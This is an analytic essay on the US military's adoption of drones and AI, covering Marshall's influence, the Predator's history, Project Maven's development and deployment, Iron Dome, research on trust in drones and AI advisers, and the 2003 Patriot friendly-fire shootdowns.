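This evidence shows that Marshall knew people who later spent money on things he favored. It is weaker evidence that he changed their minds. Kendall had been responsible for many of the programs that did well in the Gulf War, so he may have got the idea from the weapons themselves. Roche had reasons to like drones before he joined Marshall's working group. As a young naval officer off Vietnam, he had seen drones at work, including one that found enemy patrol boats hidden beneath a hospital. He had also taken part in search and rescue, and remembered crying over pilots he couldn't reach.

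Marshall's influence also had limits. During the Clinton administration, a senior Pentagon official told him that his revolution was no help in Bosnia or Somalia. After 2001, most new money for drones went to slow, remotely piloted aircraft rather than to the network of autonomous sensors and long-range missiles that his followers wanted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth disbanded Marshall's former office in March 2025, but the belief in moving first survives, for example in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy.

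### The Predator and the Reaper

The Predator began as a way to find the Serb artillery that was shelling Sarajevo. Early in 1993 President Clinton complained that neither the military nor the intelligence agencies could locate it. James Woolsey, the director of the CIA, soon bought two Gnat 750 drones from General Atomics, a small California company. That July, John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, ordered a more capable version for the military. According to the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of documents obtained by the journalist Richard Whittle, this version had to fly 500 miles, stay over its target for at least 24 hours and send back pictures by satellite. The Predator first flew a year later and was over Bosnia by the summer of 1995.

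General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the Air Force, set out to take control of the Predator. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) stresses his worry that the last of the Air Force's RF-4 reconnaissance jets were retiring with nothing to replace them. Schneider and Macdonald stress rivalry with the Army and Marines, which Fogleman warned his generals were close to taking over drones themselves. Both concerns may well have motivated him. The Air Force got the lead in April 1996. Within a month of taking over the flights in Bosnia, it crashed one of its three Predators there, and Army commanders complained that the aircraft spent too little time in the air.

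In the Kosovo war of 1999, commanders could see a Serbian tank on the Predator drone's video but had to describe its surroundings to a pilot by voice. The Air Force ordered a laser designator, which marks a target for other aircraft's weapons, and allowed three weeks to install it. General John Jumper had commanded American air forces in Europe during the war. On May 1, 2000, as head of Air Combat Command, he announced that he would arm the Predator with Hellfire missiles, calling it "the next logical step". But in a dissertation published the next month, Thomas Ehrhard, an Air Force colonel and authority on drones, wrote that unmanned aircraft were not close to being reliable enough for attack missions.

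Schneider and Macdonald attribute more of the decision to arm the aircraft to September 11. Roche, who became secretary of the Air Force in 2001, told them that pilots had resisted the armed Predator until "two buildings fell over". But Jumper had decided to arm it 16 months before the attacks. By July 2001 the White House wanted missile-capable aircraft ready for Afghanistan by September 1, because an unarmed Predator had filmed Osama bin Laden there at least twice in 2000. The attacks overcame the remaining resistance and brought in money, but the Air Force was already testing an armed drone before they happened.

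Robert Coventry, reviewing the book in the CIA journal Studies in Intelligence (2026), objects instead that it barely covers the CIA, and so does not test its thesis about identity on the case he considers most promising. The CIA had no corps of fighter pilots to protect, so if identity was the main obstacle, it should have moved faster than the Air Force. It did in 1993, when it bought its drones before the military had the Predator. But it was slower to treat the aircraft as a weapon. Jumper announced his decision nearly two months before George Tenet, by then the CIA's director, agreed to a plan for even unarmed flights over Afghanistan. Until September 11, Tenet and Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, disagreed about whether to use an armed Predator to kill bin Laden. The CIA's hesitation cannot have come from pilots defending their jobs, so some of the Air Force's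 may have had other causes too.

The Predator's first combat strike came on October 7, 2001. A crew in a parking lot at CIA headquarters in Virginia followed the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, to a compound and fired at it. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, but not Omar. Despite this modest result, commanders soon wanted the Predator because it could provide live video of one place for many hours.

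When Robert Gates became defense secretary in 2006, field commanders were already asking for far more Predators and Reapers than they had. Gates thought the services were neglecting the wars they were fighting in favor of ones they might fight later. Jack Shanahan, then an Air Force general, recalls in the Hoover Institution podcast *War Against Terror, the Predator Age* that Gates pressed for more every day, until the Air Force was flying as many as 65 patrols at once. Gates also replaced the Air Force's chief, General Michael Moseley, with General Norton Schwartz, who was keener on drones. The podcast links the dismissal to drones, but Gates publicly attributed it to the Air Force's careless handling of nuclear weapons. Shanahan says the Air Force accepted the drone mission on the understanding that it would not come at the expense of piloted fighters.

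The preference for elaborate aircraft affected later purchases. When the Army tried to buy a small drone that one soldier could launch, it added special military features instead of buying one already on sale. Michael Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, says this took several years and raised the price from a target of $1,000 to $17,000. At that price soldiers could no longer treat the drone as expendable, which was why the Army had wanted a cheap one.

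### How a belief in inevitability can fulfill itself

The Marine called unmanned weapons inevitable, and such predictions can help bring about what they predict. Hutto calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, citing the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance. Suppose an air force expects drones to replace its scout planes. It stops improving the planes, and ambitious officers move to the drone units. Ten years later the drones are much better than the planes, and everybody concludes the prediction was right. It may have been right anyway, but nobody can tell, because the air force didn't spend the same money on better scout planes.

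Rivals can also help make a prediction about future war come true. According to RUSI's *Andrew Marshall*, Chinese officers who followed American military technology called Marshall a "great hero" and claimed to have translated every word he wrote. If China builds long-range missiles partly because American strategists said such missiles would decide future wars, those strategists can then point to a real threat.

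Belief cannot make up for technology that doesn't work, however. In the early 2000s the Army planned Future Combat Systems, a network of light vehicles, drones and sensors. The Army had trouble getting enough secure bandwidth, and put more effort into the vehicles than into the links between them. Roadside bombs in Iraq then showed how vulnerable light vehicles were. The program failed even though it was close to what believers in a military revolution had asked for.

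### Telling belief from usefulness

The simplest alternative to Schneider and Macdonald's account is that the Predator was useful. Carl Rhodes, reviewing their book for the Australian Army Research Centre, thinks it pays too little attention to demand from the field. The Predator was not especially advanced, but over a long campaign it could watch a place for longer than piloted aircraft could.

Demand for drones kept growing after it became clear that insurgents could rarely shoot down piloted aircraft. If the military had bought drones mainly to save pilots, demand should have weakened. By the podcast's account, commanders came to value drones less for protecting pilots and more for protecting troops and civilians on the ground. That shift suggests that the long hours of video mattered more than having no pilot on board. But a broader fear of casualties may still have played a part, and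 a drone that protects troops is also useful, so this evidence can't fully separate fear of casualties from usefulness as reasons for buying drones.

Whether leaders backed a tool before or after they had evidence that it met a need also helps show how much their beliefs mattered. Jumper decided after a year in which the unarmed Predator had found targets that pilots struggled to hit, so its usefulness explains his decision fairly well. Marshall's group recommended unmanned weapons years before American forces had much experience with them, so belief probably mattered more to its recommendation.

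It would also help to compare services that had the same need for armed drones but different identities. The Navy bought far fewer than the Air Force, which could be because of its identity or because it needed them less. Schneider points out that the Navy had a different job during those years, mostly patrolling and deterring other states.

The claim that the United States neglected mines and cheap drones is the hardest to test. As with France's defensive doctrine, prejudice is hard to tell apart from sound judgment. Historians would need the studies that officials had at the time, with estimates of what each option would cost and achieve. If those studies favored mines and the Navy bought something else, that would be strong evidence that belief or identity drove the choice. Interviews are a poor substitute, because people questioned twenty years later know which weapons succeeded and may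 wrongly remember having always believed in them.

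## What internal champions do

A new tool needs somebody to find it money and users, and to defend it when the first trials go badly. An internal champion does this in roughly six steps. The champion finds a problem that already troubles commanders, then a first user who can try the tool somewhere a failure will not end the project. The champion gets around rules that would delay the tool and keeps the project going while the tool still works badly. Skeptics then have to change their minds or leave. Finally, a permanent owner takes the tool over and pays for it.

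Project Maven went through all six steps between 2017 and 2025. Its champion was Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who ran it day to day until late 2021, while General Jack Shanahan was its director and public face. The fullest account is *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year. Much of the book rests on the memories of people who worked on the project. A review, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), praises the book's neutrality but suggests that Manson's sources may sometimes have given her a curated view.

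### Drone video and roadside bombs

Cukor went to Afghanistan as an intelligence officer in 2001. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor and a young Marine hauled a computer to Kandahar that took up a helicopter seat and was useful mainly as a heater. Later, when homemade bombs were killing Marines, Cukor could not easily look up where earlier bombs had gone off. In 2011 he helped bring in software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, and it gained 250 users in eight weeks. By combining scattered records, it showed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

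Cukor concluded that the United States had plenty of firepower but often didn't know where to aim it. He wanted to send intelligence straight to the people running operations. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, describes a 2017 draft paper in which Cukor also argued that government should help venture capitalists make money from their investments. He hoped that defense spending would tie young AI companies to America before they looked for customers in China.

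Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, was more worried about a war with China, and saw AI as a step toward autonomous weapons. But the problem commanders had in 2017 was that drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes five people who stared at drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. One of Cukor's colleagues paid a San Francisco startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This impressed Work, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

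The memo that launched Maven mentioned only drone video. Manson told The Wire China that the founders meant to use AI for targeting from the start, but for several years avoided the word "targeting" even in internal discussions. They feared the project would fail before it had properly begun. The narrow description made Maven easier to approve, but it also meant that people outside the founding group, including many engineers at the companies involved, were judging a smaller project than the founders intended.

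### The first trial in Somalia

The armed services showed little interest, so the Maven team turned to people it already knew. One member knew a commander in Somalia, where a failure would upset few people in Washington. American forces were fighting there and drones were already overhead, so the team would have real video to work on. Indo-Pacific Command, which would have to fight any war with China, resisted Maven for years.

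Installing the software required many approvals. The military's computers in Somalia predated cloud computing, and anything new had to pass security and other internal checks. Cukor told his team, "If it breaks the law, don't do it", but he was less concerned about breaking policy. Some team members told Manson that they cut corners wherever they could.

The algorithms were poor. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says that developers had first trained them on things like wedding cakes and bridal veils. The algorithms mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. The software also examined each video frame separately, so it might detect a man in one frame, miss him in the next and detect him again in the one after. This made the marker on the screen blink on and off while the analysts were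 trying to watch him. The analysts soon stopped using the software, and the special operators there disconnected it.

Maven then sent someone who understood how analysts watch drone video. This person worked shifts beside them as what Manson calls free labor, and gradually persuaded them to switch the algorithms back on and adjust them. They had to decide, for instance, whether the software should draw a box around a person or cover them with a colored blob, which could hide a weapon on their shoulder.

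Even the specialist trying to persuade the analysts to use Maven had doubted that it would ever work. The breakthrough came during a live raid, when an algorithm marked a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Another time, the software quickly picked out a farmer crossing a field that American forces were about to strike. The humans took about 40 seconds to notice him, but they called off the strike in time.

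These incidents changed minds, but they are weak evidence of how good the software was. Kraus reports that its detections were still wrong more than half the time. It could still be useful, because an analyst can dismiss a mark on a rock in a second or two, while missing a gunman may get someone killed. But an analyst who has to dismiss hundreds of rocks will stop looking at the marks. To know whether the software helped overall, Maven would have had to compare the number of people it found that analysts had missed with the time and attention spent on false marks.

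Cukor argued that the military had to use AI in battle before it was ready, because nothing else would improve it or teach troops to trust it. The experience in Somalia partly supports his argument. The choice between a box and a blob depended on what working analysts needed to see, but the flickering could have been found by playing video in an office.

By the end of 2018, more than 60 sites were using Maven, including at least eight in Afghanistan. Many of its intended users remained reluctant, so the number of sites is better evidence of adoption than of reliance.

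### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Cukor considered Google the best AI company in the world and wanted to work with its research laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain. DeepMind never replied and Google Brain showed little interest, so he ended up with Google Cloud, a newer business that was looking for customers. He hoped it would build a "Google Earth for war", a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot and get the coordinates of a target.

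In 2018 Google employees discovered that their company was working on Maven. They protested, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. A small company called Xnor.ai then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought it and ended the smaller company's work for Maven.

Cukor meanwhile flew to see Palantir, which had made enemies by suing the Army in 2016 for the right to compete for a contract. The company was reluctant to take the job. Its engineers saw themselves as data analysts rather than interface designers, and according to Aki Jain, a senior Palantir engineer, they were biased against AI until Cukor persuaded them otherwise. Palantir built a prototype in about six months, competing with several others. The prototype became the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield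 data, AI detections and target workflows on one map.

The competition may not have been very open. Manson concludes that Cukor always expected Palantir to win, and reports that he spent hours at its offices on Friday nights. He also told the company that officials found it arrogant, and coached it on its manners. Critics accused him of favoritism, which he denies. As far as Manson could establish, nobody upheld the accusations, and Cukor never went to work for Palantir.

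Cukor may simply have believed that Palantir's software was the best, since he had watched it succeed in Afghanistan. But even an honest belief can distort a competition, because the other companies have to win over a judge who has already made up his mind. The early preference also affects later choices. By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Several officers told Manson they would switch if something better came along. But switching gets harder as more units build their work around one company's product, and potential rivals have less reason to develop an alternative.

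### Ukraine

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether the Maven Smart System could help with targeting. The corps was a more ambitious first user than the analysts in Somalia. Its officers helped develop the software through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, later described the exercises as a model for getting AI adopted (CSET, 2024).

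Cukor left Maven in late 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine a few months later, and the corps sent people to Europe to help find Russian targets. The system broke down almost immediately. The algorithms, trained largely on desert footage, now had to recognize tanks in snow, and their detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. They also couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they couldn't be used to judge whether a strike had worked. Manson told the radio program Fresh Air (2026) that the map often took eight seconds to load because data crossed the Atlantic as many as four times on its way to the screen.

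This time the users did not disconnect it. The Americans collected satellite pictures of the Russian column outside Kyiv and had Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. Engineers repaired the network. By May the corps was regularly passing the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest", to avoid saying "targets". It passed 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. The Ukrainians once hit a target 18 minutes after the Americans identified it.

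Existential pressure helps to explain the difference from Somalia, though the country in danger was Ukraine, not the United States. American officers badly wanted to help, and a wrong detection was less dangerous because Ukrainian forces decided whether to fire. The corps had also been testing the software since 2020, whereas the analysts in Somalia were new to it. Kraus calls the war in Ukraine Maven's breakthrough, and it clearly affected Maven's reputation, but Maven's effect on the war is harder to establish. The counts of locations the corps passed to the Ukrainians don't distinguish those an algorithm found first from those people found with the help of a better map, or show how many the Ukrainians hit.

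### The critic who took it over

In 2022 the Pentagon split Maven between its Chief Digital and AI Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which makes maps and analyzes satellite images. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth became the NGA's director that year. He had spent much of his career in targeting, and Kraus describes him as a pointed skeptic of Maven. Whitworth told reporters in August 2024 that he had asked hard questions about stewardship and return on investment at his first briefing as director (Defense Writers Group, 2024).

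In May 2023, only months after the NGA took over its share of Maven, he told a conference that Maven had made some of its greatest technical advances "under NGA's watch" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The NGA's part, NGA Maven, became a program of record on November 7, 2023, which gave it a formal place in the budget. The agency told Defense Daily (2023) that it had spent nine months writing and approving requirements. The status did not cover the Maven Smart System, and the Pentagon did not order the same status for that system until March 2026.

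Whitworth's change of mind is some evidence in Maven's favor, because he understood targeting and had been willing to ask awkward questions. But he praised Maven most after it had become his agency's responsibility, when its success also reflected on him. The Pentagon has not published the evidence that persuaded him. He may have seen good classified results, or he may have decided that his agency could fix the project's faults.

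Whitworth added a check that Maven had lacked. In August 2024, more than six years after Maven put its first algorithms in the field, the NGA announced a pilot scheme to accredit AI models for analyzing imagery by examining how developers had built and tested them. Whitworth said the key issue was distinction, the duty under the laws of war to tell combatants from civilians. Nine months later, the agency had accredited two models, one of which Maven used. Whitworth would not say how many models Maven had, only that the number was significant.

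Maven's next large test came in the Middle East. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg News in February 2024 that her command had moved quickly from exercises to real operations after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023. In February 2024, American forces struck 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in reprisal for the deaths of three American soldiers, and used Maven to narrow down some of the targets. Manson knows of no earlier large Central Command operation in which the system played a part. American forces also used it against the Houthis in Yemen in 2024.

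Not everyone in the field shared headquarters' enthusiasm for the Maven Smart System. Manson told Fresh Air that as late as 2023 a senior commander who was using it gave it a C-plus, far less praise than it received in speeches. A commander might well go to war with a C-plus tool if the alternative was worse.

In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024. The figure covers people who reached it through more than 35 tools, not only the Maven Smart System, though CSIS treats it as a count of that system's users. It also doesn't measure how much they relied on what they saw. Whitworth also said that a targeting cell of 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps had matched one of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this in exercises, where the enemy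 was not trying to kill anyone or cut the network, so the comparison probably overstates how much the software helped.

In Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024, the software's developers described a decision cycle with six points at which a human was involved. The software was taking over three of these, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. The military had therefore delegated much of the work leading up to a strike, but a commander still made the final decision to order it.

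### Iron Dome and the case for breaking rules

People who defend rule-breaking champions often cite Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down short-range rockets. Brigadier General Daniel Gold, who headed military research and development at the Defense Ministry, decided in August 2005 to develop the system and set a timetable, although many officers doubted that it made sense to fire expensive missiles at cheap rockets. Hezbollah fired about 4,000 rockets at northern Israel in the summer of 2006, and that November Gold ordered full development. The defense minister did not choose Iron Dome until February 2007, and the cabinet approved it that December.

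Israel's State Comptroller, who audits the government, criticized Gold in a 2008 report. The comptroller found that Gold had ordered development before the relevant authorities approved the project, and so had made decisions that belonged to the military's chief of staff, the defense minister and the government.

Iron Dome shot down its first rocket in April 2011. The Israeli military reported that the system stopped about 85% of the rockets it engaged in November 2012 and about 90% in the summer of 2014. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied videos of the interceptors and argued that the true rate was far lower. Israeli officials rejected his analysis but have not released the data that would settle the matter. Sirens and shelters also saved many lives, but the low number of Israelis killed by the rockets would be hard to explain if almost none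 of the interceptors had worked.

So Gold was probably right about the technology. It is unclear whether he needed to break the rules. He gained at most about 18 months on the minister's decision, and the 2006 war would have shown the need for a defense against rockets even if he had waited. But the minister might not have chosen Iron Dome in 2007 without the work Gold had already ordered. We can't tell which is true from the system's performance, because Israel did not also try following the rules. We also can't tell from it whether a proper comparison would have favored a rival such as the laser that Israel and the United States had already tested against rockets.

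Gold and Cukor also took different kinds of risk. Gold started a project without authority, but Israel still tested Iron Dome before deploying it. If he had been wrong, the main loss would have been money and engineers' time. Cukor had authority but put barely tested software into operations, where a mistake could contribute to a death. Iron Dome's success is therefore a poor argument for skipping tests.

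### The costs of champions

Champions are badly placed to judge a tool they have staked their careers on. Maven's team struggled to measure whether its algorithms were better than people, partly because it had no figures for how accurate human analysts were. One key member still told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human." After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, another member wrote that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed Maven. Better software might have spotted the civilians, but nobody could be confident that Maven would have. Its detections had been wrong more than half the time in early trials, and it later failed in the snow in Ukraine.

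Someone other than the champion should therefore run the tests and have the power to stop the project. Maven's secrecy made this scrutiny harder. Its budget is classified, and it has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since soon after the Google protests. The Pentagon has good reasons to hide from an enemy what the software can and can't recognize, but the secrecy also hides the error rates from most of the people who might object to them.

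Champions also look more effective than they are because historians and journalists mostly write about the successful ones. Cukor has a book about him, and Gold is famous in Israel. Fahrney pushed the TDR-1 with similar determination, but few people outside naval history have heard of him. If 100 officers break rules to push new tools, and people remember only the ten whose tools succeed, breaking rules will seem to work every time.

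Maven had a less successful offshoot. From 2023 its developers gathered a huge collection of images of Chinese ships and tried to put their algorithms on drones meant to defend Taiwan. In a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the software recognized a Chinese destroyer. But the algorithms arrived late, the drones' manufacturers preferred their own software, and on boats with a single camera, a splash of seawater could make the software lose its target. By then the developers had money and years of experience, but no crew already in combat that needed the algorithms to work.

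A fairer test of champions would include every project the Pentagon started in 2017, not just the ones people still talk about. Researchers could then see which projects had a determined champion, which of those champions bent the rules, and what became of their tools. Manson puts the Pentagon's other AI projects at about 800, and hardly anyone has written about most of them.

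## Why users refuse a tool or defer to it too much

A champion can persuade an organization to buy a tool, but users decide whether to act on it. Some ignore a tool that would help them, and others accept a tool's mistakes when they could have caught them. In the American military, soldiers who call in air strikes have been wary of drones, even though trained crews fly them, while missile crews have trusted software that misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

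### Air controllers and drones

Between 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 troops who direct air strikes, across all the services. They used a snowball sample, in which respondents pass a survey on to people they know. Some respondents were joint terminal attack controllers, who guide aircraft onto targets near friendly troops, and others were joint fires observers, who supply target information. The researchers described missions with different levels of danger and asked respondents whether they would rather have a crewed aircraft or a drone.

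*Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) reports that 63% of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft when both the aircrew and the ground troops were in great danger. Almost 90% preferred one when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. In interviews, controllers said they would take one crewed A-10, an attack jet that specializes in supporting ground troops, over ten remotely piloted aircraft.

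Performance alone can't easily explain why controllers would prefer one crewed aircraft to ten drones. Some wanted a pilot who shared their danger, and pictured drone crews as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional tie to the troops below. They also had a technical reason, since a drone's crew sees the battlefield through a narrow camera view, which pilots compare to looking through a soda straw, while a pilot in a cockpit can look around. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts this limitation in *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), but argues that better drones can overcome much of it and that troops will learn to trust them.

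Askonas and Howard blame unfamiliarity. Howard had directed both drones and crewed aircraft as a controller in Iraq. Few controllers outside special operations had worked with armed drones before about 2010, and in 2018 the Marines still had none of their own. Askonas and Howard could find only one documented case of a drone hitting American troops in Iraq or Afghanistan, compared with dozens by crewed aircraft, though they concede that there were many more crewed aircraft. They also think danger has the opposite effect from the one the controllers believed it had, since a pilot in another country can risk the aircraft without risking their own life.

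Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), a group that included Predator and Reaper pilots, answered with combat records in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*. They report that more than 70% of Reaper strikes in the battle for Sirte, Libya, were "danger close", meaning so near friendly troops that the ground commander had to accept the risk explicitly. Some landed within 25 meters of the troops. In Manbij, Syria, Predators and Reapers carried out about 40% of the coalition's strikes. The group also criticized the sample because fires observers aren't qualified to control an air strike and about half of the Marines' controllers are aviators from crewed aircraft.

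Macdonald and Schneider define trust as willingness to use an aircraft, so these strikes are direct evidence against the idea that troops won't trust drones with their lives. They are weaker evidence about what troops prefer, because a controller has to work with whatever aircraft commanders send. The drone crews were also defending their own profession. Both sides may be right, since most of the fighting the crews cite came after the survey.

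The survey offers only weak evidence that experience builds trust. On average, respondents had worked with drones in 20% of the strikes they controlled. Those with above-average drone experience liked drones slightly more, but a gap at least that large would appear about 31% of the time even if experience made no difference. Support for drones was about twice as high among those who had more contact with drone crews, but that result wasn't statistically significant either. Even a clear correlation could mean that people who already liked drones chose to work with them. An army could test whether experience builds trust by randomly assigning some controllers to train with drone crews and comparing them with the rest.

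### What raises officers' trust in AI

Remotely flown aircraft still have a human operator to talk to. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on trust in AI. This kind of experiment shows people imaginary products with randomly varied features to measure how much each feature matters. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges read about a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology against an enemy of similar strength. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale. Lushenko wrote for the Modern War Institute that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings.

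The table shows how much trust changed when one feature changed, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Change in the imaginary technology | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| From the fewest civilian deaths to the most | −0.31 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
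| From carrying out strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.07 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust far more than anything else. The officers also trusted systems under full manual control less than those that shared control with a person, so they didn't simply prefer as little automation as possible. Telling them that China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference to their trust, although fear of falling behind a rival is a common argument for adopting AI quickly. An officer might still think the country has to buy a technology because China has it, without having more trust in it.

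Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the officers were rating battlefield technology. Although Lushenko defines trust as expecting a technology to perform reliably, an officer who gave a low score to a system that killed many civilians may have been expressing disapproval rather than doubt about its reliability.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate systems, particularly when they contributed most to the mission. People who think a tool is vital may accept more errors from it, as the simple model of danger and proof would predict. But nobody in either survey had to rely on the machine, and people may behave differently when they do.

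### Following wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied how people use advice. Their participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, labeled as either an AI system or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was sometimes wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

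In the easier rounds, participants could see the correct answer for themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%, but those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that both groups ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the measure counts anyone who received correct advice and didn't switch as rejecting it, which seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials. The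 analysis used 516, so it can't have left out many trials in which the cadet and the AI system agreed from the start.

The reason the cadets resisted bad advice better is also unclear. West Point teaches them about AI, but participants' knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% right in practice while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test in 2025 and earned a little course credit for it, whereas the public took it in 2022.

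Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI system or a person. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but an organization that exaggerates its testing of a tool can make users trust the tool too much.

A run of good results can have the same effect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tried the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016. McNeill got so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks, another driver died in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot. That driver had been watching a movie and had ignored several warnings to keep hands on the wheel. A 2016 research review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which the West Point paper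 cites, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Experience may well build trust, as the drone crews say, but it can also lead people to trust a tool more than they should.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, its software identifies and ranks threats, but a person must approve each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it.

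John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, leaving the fight to a computer was a reasonable risk. But Patriot had to work in crowded skies, where the computer could easily misidentify objects. For that reason, when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

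That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to control every step and crews switched to automatic. Critics, including Theodore Postol, disputed how many Scuds Patriot stopped, but the Army was delighted with it. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned about the risks of automatic operation, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

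Twelve years after the Gulf War, Patriot crews were again expecting Iraqi missiles. On the night of March 22–23, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. Its identification friend or foe equipment, which answers a radio query with a code, was not working. The power had probably failed, though the equipment seemed normal to the plane's crew (FlightGlobal, 2004). As the Tornado began to descend, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so it seemed to the soldiers in the battery that a missile was coming at them.

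The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* criticizes the software's criteria as too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the known threat, and a friendly jet coming in to land could meet them. The battery also had a problem with its communications equipment and was operating alone, which made it harder for the crew to check what the screen showed.

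Accounts of how long the crew had to decide differ widely. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry, quoted in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2025), gives about one minute. The two figures may cover different parts of the event. In ten seconds, a crew can do little more than accept or reject the computer's answer, whereas a minute might have been enough to call another unit if the equipment had allowed it.

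The crew fired and killed both British airmen. US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", within its procedures and rules (DVIDS, 2004). Ivor Caplin, a British defense minister, also told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defense rules and that several other factors had contributed (Caplin, 2004). If soldiers can kill allies while following the rules, preventing such deaths will require more than changing the soldiers.

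The crew's position may also help explain why they deferred to the machine when air controllers were so wary of drones. A controller may die if a drone drops a bomb in the wrong place. A Patriot crew may die if it wrongly ignores a warning, but if it wrongly believes one, someone else dies. Fear for their own lives could therefore push controllers to refuse a tool and missile crews to defer to it. None of these studies tested that idea directly.

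After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which stopped the system from firing even in automatic mode. On April 2, electromagnetic interference caused a battery's radar to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but either didn't know or had forgotten that the battery was in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The missile searched for a target and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

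American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, by including an American F-16 whose pilot destroyed a Patriot radar after it locked on to the plane, hurting nobody. That incident suggests pilots were afraid of Patriot, but the battery did not fire, so 18% is the better measure of Patriot's mistakes. Both rates are based on so few engagements that a single mistake changes them greatly, and one fewer would have halved the 18% rate.

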